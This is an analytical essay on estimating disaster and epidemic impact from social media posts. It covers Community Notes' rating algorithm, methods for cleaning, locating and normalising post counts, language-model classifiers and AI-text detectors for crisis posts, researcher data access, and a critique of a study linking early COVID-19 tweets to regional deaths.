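predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Viewpoints can be positive or negative. The predicted rating goes up when the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign, because their product is positive, and goes down when the signs differ. The program works out the viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without any information about people's politics. It can do this because people who like the same notes end up with similar numbers. The method is called matrix factorisation because it breaks a large, mostly empty table of ratings into a few numbers for each rater and each note.

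The program also penalizes large values for helpfulness and viewpoint, so that a few ratings don't have too much influence. The penalty is five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so the program attributes praise to a shared viewpoint when that can explain it.

In a simplified case, raters have viewpoints of +1 or −1 and would rate an average note 0.4. If only +1 raters have seen a note and all of them call it helpful, they each give it a 1, which is 0.6 more than they would give an average note. The program splits that 0.6 between helpfulness and viewpoint in the way that has the smallest penalty, which is 0.1 to helpfulness and 0.5 to viewpoint. Publication requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, so the note falls far short despite unanimous praise from one side.

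Ratings from the other side settle the question. Each of these two invented notes has 100 ratings.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from +1 raters | 90 of 90 | 51 of 60 |
| "Helpful" ratings from −1 raters | 2 of 10 | 34 of 40 |
| Share of all ratings that are "helpful" | 92% | 85% |
| Helpfulness score, before penalties | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Both notes pass the old 84 percent rule, and A has the larger majority. But A's ratings are 0.6 above average on one side and 0.2 below average on the other. The program takes the midpoint, 0.2, as A's helpfulness and attributes the rest to viewpoint. B's ratings are 0.45 above average on both sides, so its helpfulness is 0.45.

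Agreement between usual opponents is better evidence than agreement among allies because opponents' errors are probably less correlated. Ninety people who generally agree may all like a note for the same bad reason, but a shared political slant can't explain why people who generally disagree like it. Opponents can still be wrong together, for instance about a rumour that is popular on both sides. The score also measures whether raters find a note helpful, which is only an indirect test of whether it is true.

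The program also checks the raters. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, it scored all the notes once, dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the results less than 66 percent of the time, and scored the notes again. Only ratings made before a note had a public label counted as early, so raters could not improve their record by copying the label. Together with a similar check on people who wrote notes, this removed about half of the raters. This filtering probably makes the scores more consistent, but it could also exclude people who were right when most others were wrong.

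To test the new method, Twitter showed misleading posts to a sample of its users, some with notes and some without. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41 percent less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84 percent rule, the reduction was 22 percent. In an April 2022 survey of 15,935 people, which used new notes, the reduction for matrix factorisation was 26 percent. The lower figure is safer to use because Twitter had chosen the method based on the December results, and picking the best performer in a test tends to exaggerate how good it is. The threshold for including notes in the April survey was also lower than X's threshold for publishing them, which may have reduced the effect.

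### Accurate notes, usually late or missing

Notes that X publishes seem to be mostly accurate, at least on subjects where good evidence is easy to find. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Other studies Laprevotte cites found that notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent.

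X publishes only 9 percent of proposed Community Notes, and 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never displayed one. Published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the original post. Earlier research found that about 80 percent of a post's engagement had already happened by the time its note appeared. The low publication rate and the delay may explain why studies of the scheme's introduction found only a limited effect on misinformation across the platform, even though a note has a large effect on the post that carries it.

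Part of the delay comes from the penalty on helpfulness. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. With 100 real ratings, Note B's score would fall from 0.45 to 0.41, just enough for publication. With only 40 ratings in the same proportions, its score would be 0.37 and the note would have to wait.

Many notes stop receiving ratings before they can pass. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that passed the program's other main tests but had too low a helpfulness score. About a third of them would eventually have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44 percent received no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

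Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a test on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule selected 75 percent of the notes that X published and 35,945 that X did not. A broader sample of raters judged these additional notes about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published, so X could probably publish more notes without lowering their quality. Speed is harder to improve, because for notes that both systems published, the new rule was typically only 0.9 hours faster.

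Since July 2025, X has also allowed AI programs to write notes, which people then rate in the usual way. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that this makes the scheme faster and increases the number of helpful notes. The scheme still needs enough human raters from both sides.

Those raters can also abuse the system. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated group of 5 to 20 percent of raters could block chosen helpful notes. Raters can also pose as opponents who agree with each other. Meta, which began using X's algorithm in 2025, published only 6 percent of proposed notes and decided that its system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to introduce in more countries.

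Smaller communities also run short of attention. Members of Reddit's r/RealOrAI guess whether a picture or video is AI-generated, and the person who posted it can then reveal the answer. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) could compare the community's verdict with the answer for only 285 of 898 guessing posts, mostly because the others got too few comments within 12 hours.

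### What a raw count of posts lacks

Unlike the students in Zurich or the raters of a note, people who post about a flood aren't all answering the same question. A researcher who counts their posts may count one from a resident with water in the kitchen the same as one from a worried cousin abroad or someone complaining about the mayor.

A raw count of posts also isn't weighted by how reliable each person has been, so a joke about a flood counts as much as a careful report. Lorenz and colleagues discarded four absurd guesses that students had apparently made for fun, and Community Notes leaves out raters with poor records. But most people who post about a particular flood have never posted about one before, so they have no record to check.

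Copying is probably the most serious difference. Community Notes gives little weight to praise from people who usually agree with one another, and it scores raters on the ratings they gave before a note had a label. In a raw count, 500 reposts of one alarming photograph add 500, even if nobody who shared it has been near the water. The count's accuracy then depends heavily on whether one prominent account was right, which is also the weakness of Becker's centralised networks. Leaving out reposts helps, but it doesn't remove posts that people wrote in their own words after seeing the photograph.

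A count of posts lacks these safeguards, but it is available within minutes. A system that takes 26 hours to reach a verdict is too slow for deciding which street to evacuate tonight. Researchers who use the count have to make up for the missing safeguards themselves, starting by deciding which posts to include and which place each one describes.

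## How is a count of posts turned into an estimate for a place?

When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017, researchers collected about 24 million tweets. In *CrisiSense-RAG*, Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi (2026) kept only 458,453 of them, or 1.9 percent, to help estimate how much of each ZIP code had flooded. A count therefore depends heavily on which posts researchers choose to keep.

### Choosing and cleaning the posts

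Researchers usually start with a list of keywords. A search for "flood" returns posts about flooded inboxes and misses a post saying that the river is in the living room. Li explains that narrow lists miss slang, abbreviations and indirect references, while broad lists bring in irrelevant posts. Researchers therefore tend to search broadly, check the results, and then revise the list or filter the posts.

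Xiao and colleagues kept tweets with words such as "flood" or "rescue" and rejected those with words such as "spotify" or "music." For wildfires, Yao and colleagues instead instructed a language model to reject unrelated adverts and posts about sports teams or songs called Wildfire, rumours that spread like wildfire, or fires on other continents.

Keyword errors do the most harm when they differ between places. A list of English words would miss many posts from a mainly Spanish-speaking district, so the district would look calm on the map even if the researcher collected posts for longer.

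Xiao and colleagues removed all reposts, which made up about 57 percent of the Harvey tweets. Reposts are useful for studying how a warning spreads, but they are poor evidence of how many people are in trouble. Keyword and spam filters then removed about 96 percent of the remaining tweets.

Xiao and colleagues filtered out posts with too many hashtags or links, which catches crude spam. Some automated accounts post accurate information but should also be removed. If an account posts every new reading from a river gauge, counting its posts makes the crowd's estimate partly a copy of the official one.

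The researcher then counts each remaining person once. If the posts are scored, for instance by how much damage they describe, the researcher follows the same principle and averages each person's scores before averaging across people. Li describes an index of vaccine acceptance that worked this way.

### Finding the place

Very few posts come with coordinates. *Finding Eyewitness Tweets During Crises* (2014) put the share at 1 percent of tweets, and *Not in My Backyard* (2025) found coordinates on fewer than 1 percent of posts in a 2025 sample from X about homelessness. To locate the rest, researchers rely on other clues, which Li's guide sorts into the types below.

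| Clue | What it locates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | The post itself | Very few posts have them |
| User's profile | The author's home | Often vague or out of date |
| Places named in the text | Usually the event | Many towns share a name, and a post may name several places |
| Page for a business or facility | The business or facility | Only on review sites such as Google Maps and Yelp |
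| Contents of a photograph | The scene it shows | Different places can look alike |

Researchers often try several clues to location in turn. *Not in My Backyard* starts with the user's profile, then looks at the user's posts and finally, for ordinary users, at where their friends are. This located about 80 percent of users. *A Multimodal, Multilingual, and Multidimensional Pipeline for Fine-grained Crowdsourcing Earthquake Damage Evaluation* (2025) starts with coordinates, then the text, and uses the profile last. The profile is more useful for studying local attitudes, which requires knowing where people live, than for studying an earthquake, which requires knowing where the ground shook.

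The method of assigning posts to places also matters when the number of people posting is later divided by the number of users in a place, because both counts should be drawn from the same group. If the researcher uses the places named in the text, someone in Chicago who writes about a cousin in Houston is counted as a Houston poster but not as a Houston user. A famous city could then look badly hit because outsiders were talking about it.

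Location errors can assign posts from a badly hit district to its neighbours, which makes the districts look more alike than they are. Xiao and colleagues found that errors in their damage estimates clustered in neighbouring ZIP codes, partly because tweets with no precise location could affect the estimates for several ZIP codes. *Assessing On-the-Ground Disaster Impact Using Online Data Sources* (2025), which used Reddit posts and news articles, also found that location errors sometimes caused errors in its models' output. Li recommends drawing conclusions about cities or counties in most cases, because posts rarely have locations precise enough to support a map of individual streets.

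### Dividing by residents or by users

The next step is to turn the count into post intensity:

post intensity = people posting about the event ÷ residents or active users × 1,000.

The choice between residents and active users can reverse the result, as it does for these two invented towns after a flood.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Active users | 10,000 | 5,000 |
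| People posting about the flood | 250 | 200 |
| Posters per 1,000 residents | 5 | 4 |
| Posters per 1,000 active users | 25 | 40 |

A looks worse off when posts are divided by the number of residents, and B looks worse off when they are divided by the number of active users. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. If users post independently, the first gap is more than twice the size of a typical random difference, and the second is more than four times. A researcher who tried only one divisor could report a statistically significant result without knowing that the other gives a significant result in the opposite direction.

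It is usually better to divide the number of posts by active users than by residents, because residents without an account could not have posted. Dividing by residents makes flooding look worse in a place where more of them use the platform. Using active users removes that error, but the estimate still doesn't cover residents who never post.

The drawback is that researchers usually have to estimate the number of active users from the posts themselves, whereas the number of residents comes from a census. In this example, the estimate could be quite wrong without changing the order, because B stays ahead unless it has more than 8,000 active users instead of 5,000.

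Researchers should also use posts from before the event to decide who counts as active. A storm brings lapsed users back to the platform, probably most of all where it does the most damage. Counting them as active would inflate the divisor in the worst-hit towns and make those towns look less affected.

With either divisor, researchers often leave out places with very few users. In the vaccine study that Li describes, the index matched later vaccination rates and surveys more closely in counties with at least a modest number of active users.

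### Comparing with an ordinary day

Some towns talk about flooding all the time, perhaps because they have a river festival or a long-running argument about a dam. To see whether today is unusual, researchers compare a town with its own recent past:

surge = (today's count − mean of recent days) ÷ standard deviation of recent days.

The standard deviation measures how much the count normally varies from day to day. If an average of 40 people a day have been posting about floods, with a standard deviation of 10, and 75 people post today, the surge is (75 − 40)/10 = 3.5. A common alert threshold is 3.

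If daily counts followed a bell curve, a town would pass that threshold by chance about once in 740 days, so a system watching 1,000 towns would raise more than one false alarm a day. Real counts cause more false alarms, because people post in bursts about football matches and films as well as floods.

The formula works badly in towns with very few posts. If a village had one post about flooding in the past ten days and has two today, its surge is about 6. Requiring a minimum count, such as 20 people, prevents most of these alarms.

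It can also miss a danger that builds slowly. Suppose the count rises by 10 a day for two weeks, from 10 to 140, and reaches 150 today. The mean of the past two weeks is 75 and the standard deviation is about 42, so the surge is only 1.8, even though 15 times as many people are posting as two weeks ago. The surge is small because the baseline includes the early part of the crisis. This problem is more likely in an epidemic than in an earthquake, and can be avoided by using a baseline from before the first reports.

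A high surge means that today is unusual for that town. The town isn't necessarily worse off than one with a lower surge, because a town where people normally post very little needs fewer posts to reach the same score.

### Checking the estimate

The last step is to check the estimate against a ground truth. Xiao and colleagues gave four language models tweets, calls to Houston's 311 service line, rainfall readings and aerial photographs, and asked them to estimate the flooded share of 110 ZIP codes. Measured against a FEMA flood map, the models' average errors ranged from 9 to 20 percentage points. Without the tweets, the errors grew by 4.4 to 7.5 points, so the tweets contained information that the other sources lacked.

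Estimates can be far off for particular places even when the average error is small. In one ZIP code, 72 percent of the land had flooded but a model estimated 35 percent, because most of the tweets were about closed highways and didn't show how far the water had spread into residential streets. In another, 38 percent had flooded but the model estimated 70 percent from vivid tweets about a bayou far over its banks. Where there were few posts or calls, the models sometimes gave estimates near zero despite flooding. A simple count would probably have similar errors, since a flooded landmark attracts more posts than a flooded back street.

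The estimate and the ground truth also have to measure the same thing. When Xiao and colleagues asked models for "damage severity," the models tended to give high percentages in response to dramatic language. The researchers had to specify that they meant the average damage across all buildings, so that 50 flooded homes in a neighbourhood of 500 implied about 10 percent.

A count of posts can also match damage well because many versions of the count were tried. Five keyword lists, with or without reposts, divided by the number of residents or users, over three time periods, give 60 counts. Even if posts had nothing to do with damage, one of the 60 might match it well by luck. The best protection is to make these choices using one disaster and test them on another.

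### Language models as readers

A careful reader could usually tell an eyewitness from a distant commentator, but nobody can read millions of posts overnight. In 2014, *Finding Eyewitness Tweets During Crises* tried to automate the task by looking for language patterns that distinguished tweets written inside a crisis region from those written outside it. A researcher can now ask a language model whether the author describes something they saw, where it happened, and which words in the post show this. Having those words makes the answer easier for a person to check.

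Studies of how well models read disaster posts mostly test whether they can sort posts by subject. They usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the posts a model selects that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct posts that it selects):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

*Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (2026) compared several language models with human labels, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Qwen3, which did best in nearly every category, scored 0.89 on tweets about injured or dead people but only 0.39 on requests and urgent needs. If its precision and recall on requests were equal, it missed about six in ten requests, and about six in ten of the tweets it labelled as requests were something else.

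*Evaluating robustness of LLMs on crisis related microblogs* (2025) also found that models perform poorly on urgent requests and that typing errors can make them less accurate. This is worrying because people typing on phones during a flood are likely to make mistakes. A model's score for sorting posts by subject is also only a rough guide to how well it can spot eyewitnesses, because a neighbour's account of a death and a foreign newspaper's headline about it both belong under "injured or dead people."

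Finding the affected place in a post is harder than finding place names. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tweet about deaths in a fire in the Greek town of Mati. The tweet also has hashtags for Athens and Greece, but only Mati belongs on a map of the damage. In the paper's tests, a large language model scored 0.84 to 0.86 at finding every place named in a post, compared with 0.81 for the best older tool. A smaller model trained to find only the affected places scored 0.74.

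The score fell to 0.55 on tweets about the 2019 earthquake in Pakistan, which were left out of the training. Only half of the places named in those tweets had been hit, compared with two thirds or more in the other three disasters tested separately.

The models also returned place names that did not appear in the posts. Hameed and colleagues used a simple program to delete these names, which in one test raised precision from 0.66 to 0.78 without lowering recall.

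Photographs can reveal a location even when the text does not. *DisasterTD* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read street signs and shop names in pictures from Hurricane Harvey and look them up on a map. A sign for a chain restaurant may match dozens of branches, so a second program compares the photograph with satellite images and sometimes street views of each possible location. The system placed 72 percent of the pictures within a kilometre of the right spot and 47 percent within 50 metres.

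Its median error was 0.68 kilometres, but a few large errors raised the mean to 11 kilometres. *Not Where You Think* (2026), which studies such methods as a threat to privacy, found a larger gap between median and mean with ordinary photographs. The better of its two models had a median error of 9 kilometres and a mean of 521. A median error of 9 kilometres may be small enough for counting posts by county, but it is too large for sending a boat to the right street.

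Individual people's errors partly cancel out across a crowd, but a model's errors may not, because the same model classifies every post. If it detects 90 percent of eyewitness reports in a town where people write standard English and 60 percent in a town where they don't, the second town will look calmer than it is. Researchers should measure a model's accuracy separately for each place or language.

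Language models can also judge whether a post is plausible. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) applies this to more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes. The model compares each post with the US Geological Survey's estimate of the impact, then rates the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence from 0 to 100.

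This could help an emergency manager decide what to read first. But deleting the implausible posts and using the rest to check the official estimate would be a mistake, because the estimate influenced which posts remain. If the official model missed a badly damaged town, the posts from that town might be the ones that looked implausible. Douglas and colleagues recognise this risk and don't treat the official estimate as ground truth. They keep uncertain posts in view because some may be important exceptions that need checking.

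### Bots, AI-written posts and fake pictures

In the two-town example, 250 people posted in A and 200 in B. Someone with 51 fake accounts posing as residents of B could put B ahead both on the raw count and per resident. Real people can also inflate the count without lying, for example if campaigners for a new flood barrier all agree to post on the same evening, when no streets are flooded.

Deleting identical messages removes the crudest campaigns, but a language model can easily word each message differently. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested whether software can recognise posts written by a language model. They had a language model write new versions of 3,000 real posts from nine disasters, using the same facts, and then tried 14 combinations of detection methods and models.

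Zhou and Zhan scored each detector by how often it would rate a random AI-written post as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the 14 detectors scored between 0.40 and 0.52. When they set the detectors to raise few false alarms, the best one caught only 3.6 percent of the AI-written posts.

Another detector reached 0.82 after training on disaster posts, but it relied mostly on superficial features such as hashtags, punctuation and length. A simple program using only seven such features scored 0.78 on the task of telling original human posts from factual AI-written ones. Anyone trying to deceive the detector could easily change these features.

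Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not be used to establish whether a post is true, because a person can post a false rumour and a flood victim can use a language model to translate a genuine call for help. Zhou and Zhan therefore recommend checking the claim against other evidence and considering whether the source is accountable. For a count, this could mean comparing a sudden cluster of posts with emergency calls from the same streets.

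Fake pictures can cause trouble without affecting the count. In December 2025, Network Rail stopped trains over a bridge in Lancaster, England, after an apparently AI-generated picture showed it badly damaged following a small earthquake. Inspectors confirmed within hours that the bridge was intact because they had only one bridge to check. A hundred fake pictures from a hundred streets would be much harder to deal with during a real disaster.

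### Getting the data

Most research on counting posts has used Twitter because academics could download tweets in bulk for free. Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, in 2024, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data for research* (Gardener, 2026).

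The European Union's Digital Services Act has reopened some access by requiring platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to share data with researchers. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) describes this requirement as helpful but not a perfect solution. Reddit joined the list of these platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Researchers who need only public posts apply directly to the platform. The European Commission (2025) requires them to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and collect only the data they need to study "systemic risks." Researchers who want to measure a flood may find this last condition hard to meet, because the platform does not create that risk. A study of fake disaster posts would probably qualify more easily.

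Researchers need approval from a national regulator to get a platform's internal data, such as how it recommends posts. This route opened on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Nearly seven months later, regulators and platforms were still meeting to help get the first requests started, as the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes.

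X has been slow to comply with EU transparency requirements. In July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan for giving researchers access and gave it six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Even when access works, an application process is of little use to someone who needs posts while a flood is happening.

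As a result, much of the recent work applies new language models to old tweets. Xiao and colleagues used tweets from 2017, and Douglas and colleagues used collections from earlier projects. These studies are good tests of the models, but they are weaker evidence of what a count of posts on X would show today, because the platform's users and the way it spreads posts may have changed.

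## Did early tweets show where COVID-19 would kill most people?

Turiel and colleagues took their tweets from a public collection of posts about the new coronavirus dating back to 21 January 2020. They also tested Spain and the United States, where early tweets matched later deaths less closely than in Italy. Italian officials had already announced more by the time of the tweets than the paper's title implies.

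### Tweets in February, deaths in April

Turiel and colleagues matched more than half of the tweets to a region. For Italy, they divided each region's daily count of distinct users by its number of social media users. They had no such figures for Spain or the United States, so they divided by the number of residents instead.

They then looked for a surge above the common threshold of 3, measured against a two-week baseline. They averaged each region's tweet intensity over those days and compared it with the region's total deaths about six weeks later, which they rounded down to a month.

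| | Italy | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in tweets | 21–24 February | 24–26 February | 3–4 March |
| Date of death count | 7 April | 7 April | 14 April |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Score that 1 in 20 random shuffles beat | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Score that 1 in 100 random shuffles beat | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

All three correlations are higher than chance would usually produce, and Italy's is much higher. If tweets and deaths follow roughly bell-shaped patterns, a correlation of 0.66 means that for two Italian regions picked at random, the one with more tweets per user would also have more deaths about 74 percent of the time. The figure is about 68 percent for Spain and 60 percent for the United States, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

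In each country, the region with the highest tweet intensity also had the most deaths. These were Lombardy, Madrid and New York.

Each country has few regions, so the correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with a true correlation from 0.3 to 0.85 in Italy, 0.06 to 0.8 in Spain and 0.04 to 0.54 in the United States. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the approximation assumes that regions are independent, but neighbouring regions share infections and news.

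### Tweets against population

Tweet intensity is measured per person but the deaths are totals, which complicates the comparison. A region with more people will usually have more deaths, even if its residents are in no greater danger. If 50 in every 100,000 people die in both a region of 10 million and a region of 100,000, the first has 5,000 deaths and the second has 50, but an accurate crowd would tweet at the same rate in both.

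Turiel and colleagues therefore tried to predict deaths from tweet intensity alone, from population alone, and from both together. They used the logarithm of deaths, so that the step from 10 deaths to 100 counts as much as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. They fitted each model twice, once weighting all regions equally and once giving populous regions more weight. The table gives the R-squared values.

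| Predictor | Italy | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regions count equally* | | | |
| Tweets | 0.489 | 0.402 | 0.073 |
| Population | 0.431 | 0.475 | 0.680 |
| Both | 0.737 | 0.477 | 0.681 |
| *Populous regions count more* | | | |
| Tweets | 0.798 | 0.684 | 0.340 |
| Population | 0.456 | 0.482 | 0.189 |
| Both | 0.857 | 0.748 | 0.343 |

When regions count equally, the tweets add a lot to what population alone shows about deaths in Italy. Adding them to a model based on population raises R-squared from 0.431 to 0.737. In Spain they raise it only from 0.475 to 0.477, and in the United States from 0.680 to 0.681. Adding random numbers instead would raise R-squared more in both countries, by about 0.03 on average in Spain and 0.007 in the United States.

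Tweets do much better in the weighted results, where they add 0.40 to population's score in Italy, 0.27 in Spain and 0.15 in the United States. Turiel and colleagues rely mainly on these results to conclude that tweets predicted deaths better than population did in Italy and Spain.

Weighting makes sense because tweet intensity is less reliable in small regions, where it depends on relatively few users. But weighting also gives more influence to places like Lombardy, where the prediction was right, and less to the small regions where it may have been wrong. The weighted R-squared measures the share explained of a different total variation, in which large regions matter more, so it isn't a better estimate of the same quantity. This is why population can account for 68 percent of the variation between US states in one version and 19 percent in the other, with the same states and the same deaths.

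The order in which the results appeared is a reason to prefer the unweighted version. An earlier paper, *Wisdom of the crowds in forecasting COVID-19 spreading severity* (Turiel and Aste, April 2020), covered only Italy and counted regions equally. Its three R-squared values match the unweighted Italian ones in the table. The researchers added Spain and the United States later, so those countries can test a pattern first noticed in Italy. Once population is taken into account, the pattern appears in those two countries only with the weights, and nothing in the later paper shows that the researchers chose the weights before seeing the results.

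In Italy, dividing by the number of social media users instead of residents strengthened the relationship. Such figures were lacking for the two new countries, which may have hidden part of a real relationship there.

### Capitals, neighbours and an earlier surge

Lazio, the region around Rome, had far more tweets than its deaths would suggest. Turiel and colleagues attribute this to politicians and public bodies tweeting from Rome, and to location software that assigned users who gave their location only as "Italy" to the capital. Turiel and Aste left Lazio out of their models in the 2020 analysis. The 2021 paper presumably leaves it out of those models too, since the unweighted Italian scores did not change. Washington, D.C. also had a disproportionate number of tweets.

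These are good reasons to distrust a capital's count, and they apply equally to Madrid. Politicians tweet from there too, and software that places "Italy" in Rome would probably place "Spain" in Madrid. But Madrid had the most deaths in Spain, so any extra tweets would have made the prediction look better. Leaving out all three capitals would have been fairer, and might have lowered the Spanish scores considerably.

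The researchers also merged Madrid with neighbouring Castilla-La Mancha because many people commute between them. This is sensible for a disease that spreads through contact, but they kept Washington separate even though people commute there from Maryland and Virginia.

In the United States, tweeting first passed the threshold for a surge around 25 February, a week before the surge in the table. Turiel and colleagues set this earlier surge aside because no change in US cases or deaths explained it. They were probably right that it had little to do with local conditions, since it came during the Italian and Spanish surges and may have been a response to news from Europe. But a health official watching the count on 26 February would not have known that a second surge was coming. Using cases and deaths to decide which surge is genuine also gives up part of the method's main advantage, that it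 should work before those figures are available.

### What Italians could already read

Turiel and colleagues describe the Italian tweets as coming before any official regional data. The tweets did come before the regional tables that the government began publishing on 24 February, but by then officials had been announcing regional figures at press conferences for three days, and the news media had been repeating them.

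At 18:07 on Friday 21 February, ANSA's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported that Lombardy's welfare councillor had urged people in Codogno, Castiglione d'Adda and Casalpusterlengo, three towns near Lodi, to stay at home. Less than an hour later, ANSA reported 14 cases in Lombardy and two in Veneto. Medical Xpress' *10 Italian towns in lockdown over coronavirus fears* (2020) reported the same day that authorities had closed schools and bars in ten towns and asked more than 50,000 people to stay at home.

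The next day, Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Coronavirus, due le vittime in Italia* (2020) reported two deaths, 46 infections in Lombardy and 12 in Veneto, along with the first cases in Milan and Turin. On Sunday 23 February, the head of Italy's civil protection department gave figures for three regions, according to The Weekend Leader's *Italy reports 152 confirmed COVID-19 cases with 3 deaths* (2020). That day, Lombardy's officials placed 62 of the region's 112 cases in the area south of Lodi, 16 in the province of Cremona, six in Pavia and three each in Milan and Bergamo, according to VareseNews' *Coronavirus, 112 i casi in Lombardia* (2020). By noon on Monday, the Civil Protection Department's *Coronavirus* (2020) listed five deaths and cases in five regions, including four cases in Piedmont and three in Lazio.

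| Confirmed cases | Lombardy | Veneto | Emilia-Romagna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February, evening | 14 | 2 | – |
| 22 February | 46 | 12 | – |
| 23 February | 110 | 21 | 9 |
| 24 February, noon | 167 | 27 | 18 |

The surge in tweets covers exactly these four days, so the tweets came at the same time as the official figures, not before them. One passage in the 2021 paper also states that Italy had no deaths in this period, but the newspapers reported deaths, and the paper's own abstract mentions deaths in two regions.

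Lombardy had 14 of the 16 cases that ANSA reported on the first evening and about three quarters of the national total on 24 February, so nobody needed special insight to see that it was worst hit. Turiel and colleagues nevertheless use Twitter users' reactions to Lombardy as an example of the crowd's insight. They write that users reacted as if Lombardy were in greater danger than Veneto and Emilia-Romagna, even though those regions seemed no less affected at first.

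Without Twitter, a newspaper reader could have ranked Italy's 20 regions by the number of cases announced at noon on 24 February. Only five regions had cases, so the other 15 would have tied for last place. By a rough calculation, that tie would have kept the ranking's Spearman correlation with later deaths to 0.76 at most, even if those five regions went on to have the most deaths in the same order.

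The actual order of deaths was a little different. On 22 March, VerbanoNews (2020) reported an official statement that almost 84 percent of Italy's deaths had occurred in Lombardy, Piedmont and Emilia-Romagna. All three regions were on the list of 24 February, but they did not include Veneto, which had been second on it. If Lombardy had the most deaths, followed by Emilia-Romagna and then Piedmont, and Veneto and Lazio were anywhere in the top ten, the newspaper reader's ranking would have scored between 0.56 and 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the tweets. So the announced cases might have predicted the order of deaths about as well as the tweets did, or better.

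Fifteen regions had no announced cases, so case counts could not distinguish between them. Tweets could, which makes these regions the best place to look for knowledge that was not in the news. If tweet intensity ranked them roughly in order of later deaths, the tweets would have contained information that no official figure did.

Turiel and colleagues compared tweets only with population, so their results can't show whether Twitter users contributed information of their own or mostly reflected what they had seen in the news. A fuller comparison would first predict deaths from population, announced cases, distance from Codogno and the amount of news coverage about each region, then add the tweets. R-squared would rise clearly if users had contributed their own information, but barely if their tweets mostly reflected the news.

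### Did residents know more than the news?

Turiel and colleagues acknowledge that regional figures were scattered across the news. They argue that people combined these reports with what they knew locally and compared views, so that the total volume of discussion reflected a fairly accurate judgement of the risk. This is plausible, because someone in Piacenza, just across the Po from the closed towns, might know how many neighbours worked in Codogno or had visited its hospital, while an epidemiologist in Rome probably would not.

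The Italian data offer some support. Tweeting about the virus peaked in late January, perhaps because of the news from China, and again in February, when the peak differed much more between regions. National attention alone therefore doesn't explain the regional differences, but the explanation need not be local knowledge. People in Lombardy had more reason to tweet because the news was about Lombardy and officials were closing schools there. To the extent that people were reacting to the closures, their tweets partly reflected officials' judgement.

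Calls to Lombardy's emergency services suggest that worry was rising faster than illness. *CoViD-19, learning from the past* (Rivieccio, Micheletti and colleagues, 2021) reports that calls to the general emergency number in the province of Milan rose from 5,086 on 16 February to 6,798 on 21 February and 10,657 the next day. Many of the callers wanted information. Operators passed genuine medical calls on to separate control rooms, where calls did not peak in the first days. A raw count of calls to the general number would have made the medical emergency seem to start earlier than it did.

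Rivieccio and colleagues also collected 16,216 Italian tweets that mentioned an emergency number together with words such as "doctor" or "ambulance." These tweets first surged between 21 and 25 February, around the time of the first local lockdowns. A later peak on 14 March followed the death of an emergency operator from COVID-19. The researchers concluded that tweets were a "weak signal" for forecasting outbreaks and better suited to measuring how people perceived them. They didn't assign the tweets to places, so this result is about timing and doesn't show whether tweets could rank regions.

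Better evidence of local knowledge comes from earlier in the winter, before Europeans knew the virus was spreading among them. Lopreite, Panzarasa and colleagues searched for tweets about pneumonia in seven countries from mid-December 2019 to 21 January 2020 for *Early warnings of COVID-19 outbreaks across Europe from social media* (2021). They removed tweets that linked to news stories or mentioned China or the coronavirus, and left out users with 2,000 or more followers. Mentions of pneumonia were unusually high compared with the previous winter in every country except Germany, although the evidence for Poland was weaker. Many of the users were in places that later had early outbreaks, such as Lombardy, Madrid and the Paris region.

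Those places also have large populations, so they would produce many tweets about pneumonia in any winter. Lopreite and colleagues partly deal with this by mapping the increase over the previous year. The sample is still small, with only 2,716 users across all seven countries that winter after filtering.

Lopreite and colleagues also ran a more general search, for tweets containing the word "coronavirus". The number of users who posted them in December and January closely followed the population of each European region (R-squared 0.968), which they interpret as the effect of news reaching people everywhere. When they instead searched for a symptom and removed tweets that were probably about the news, the pattern looked more like the later outbreaks.

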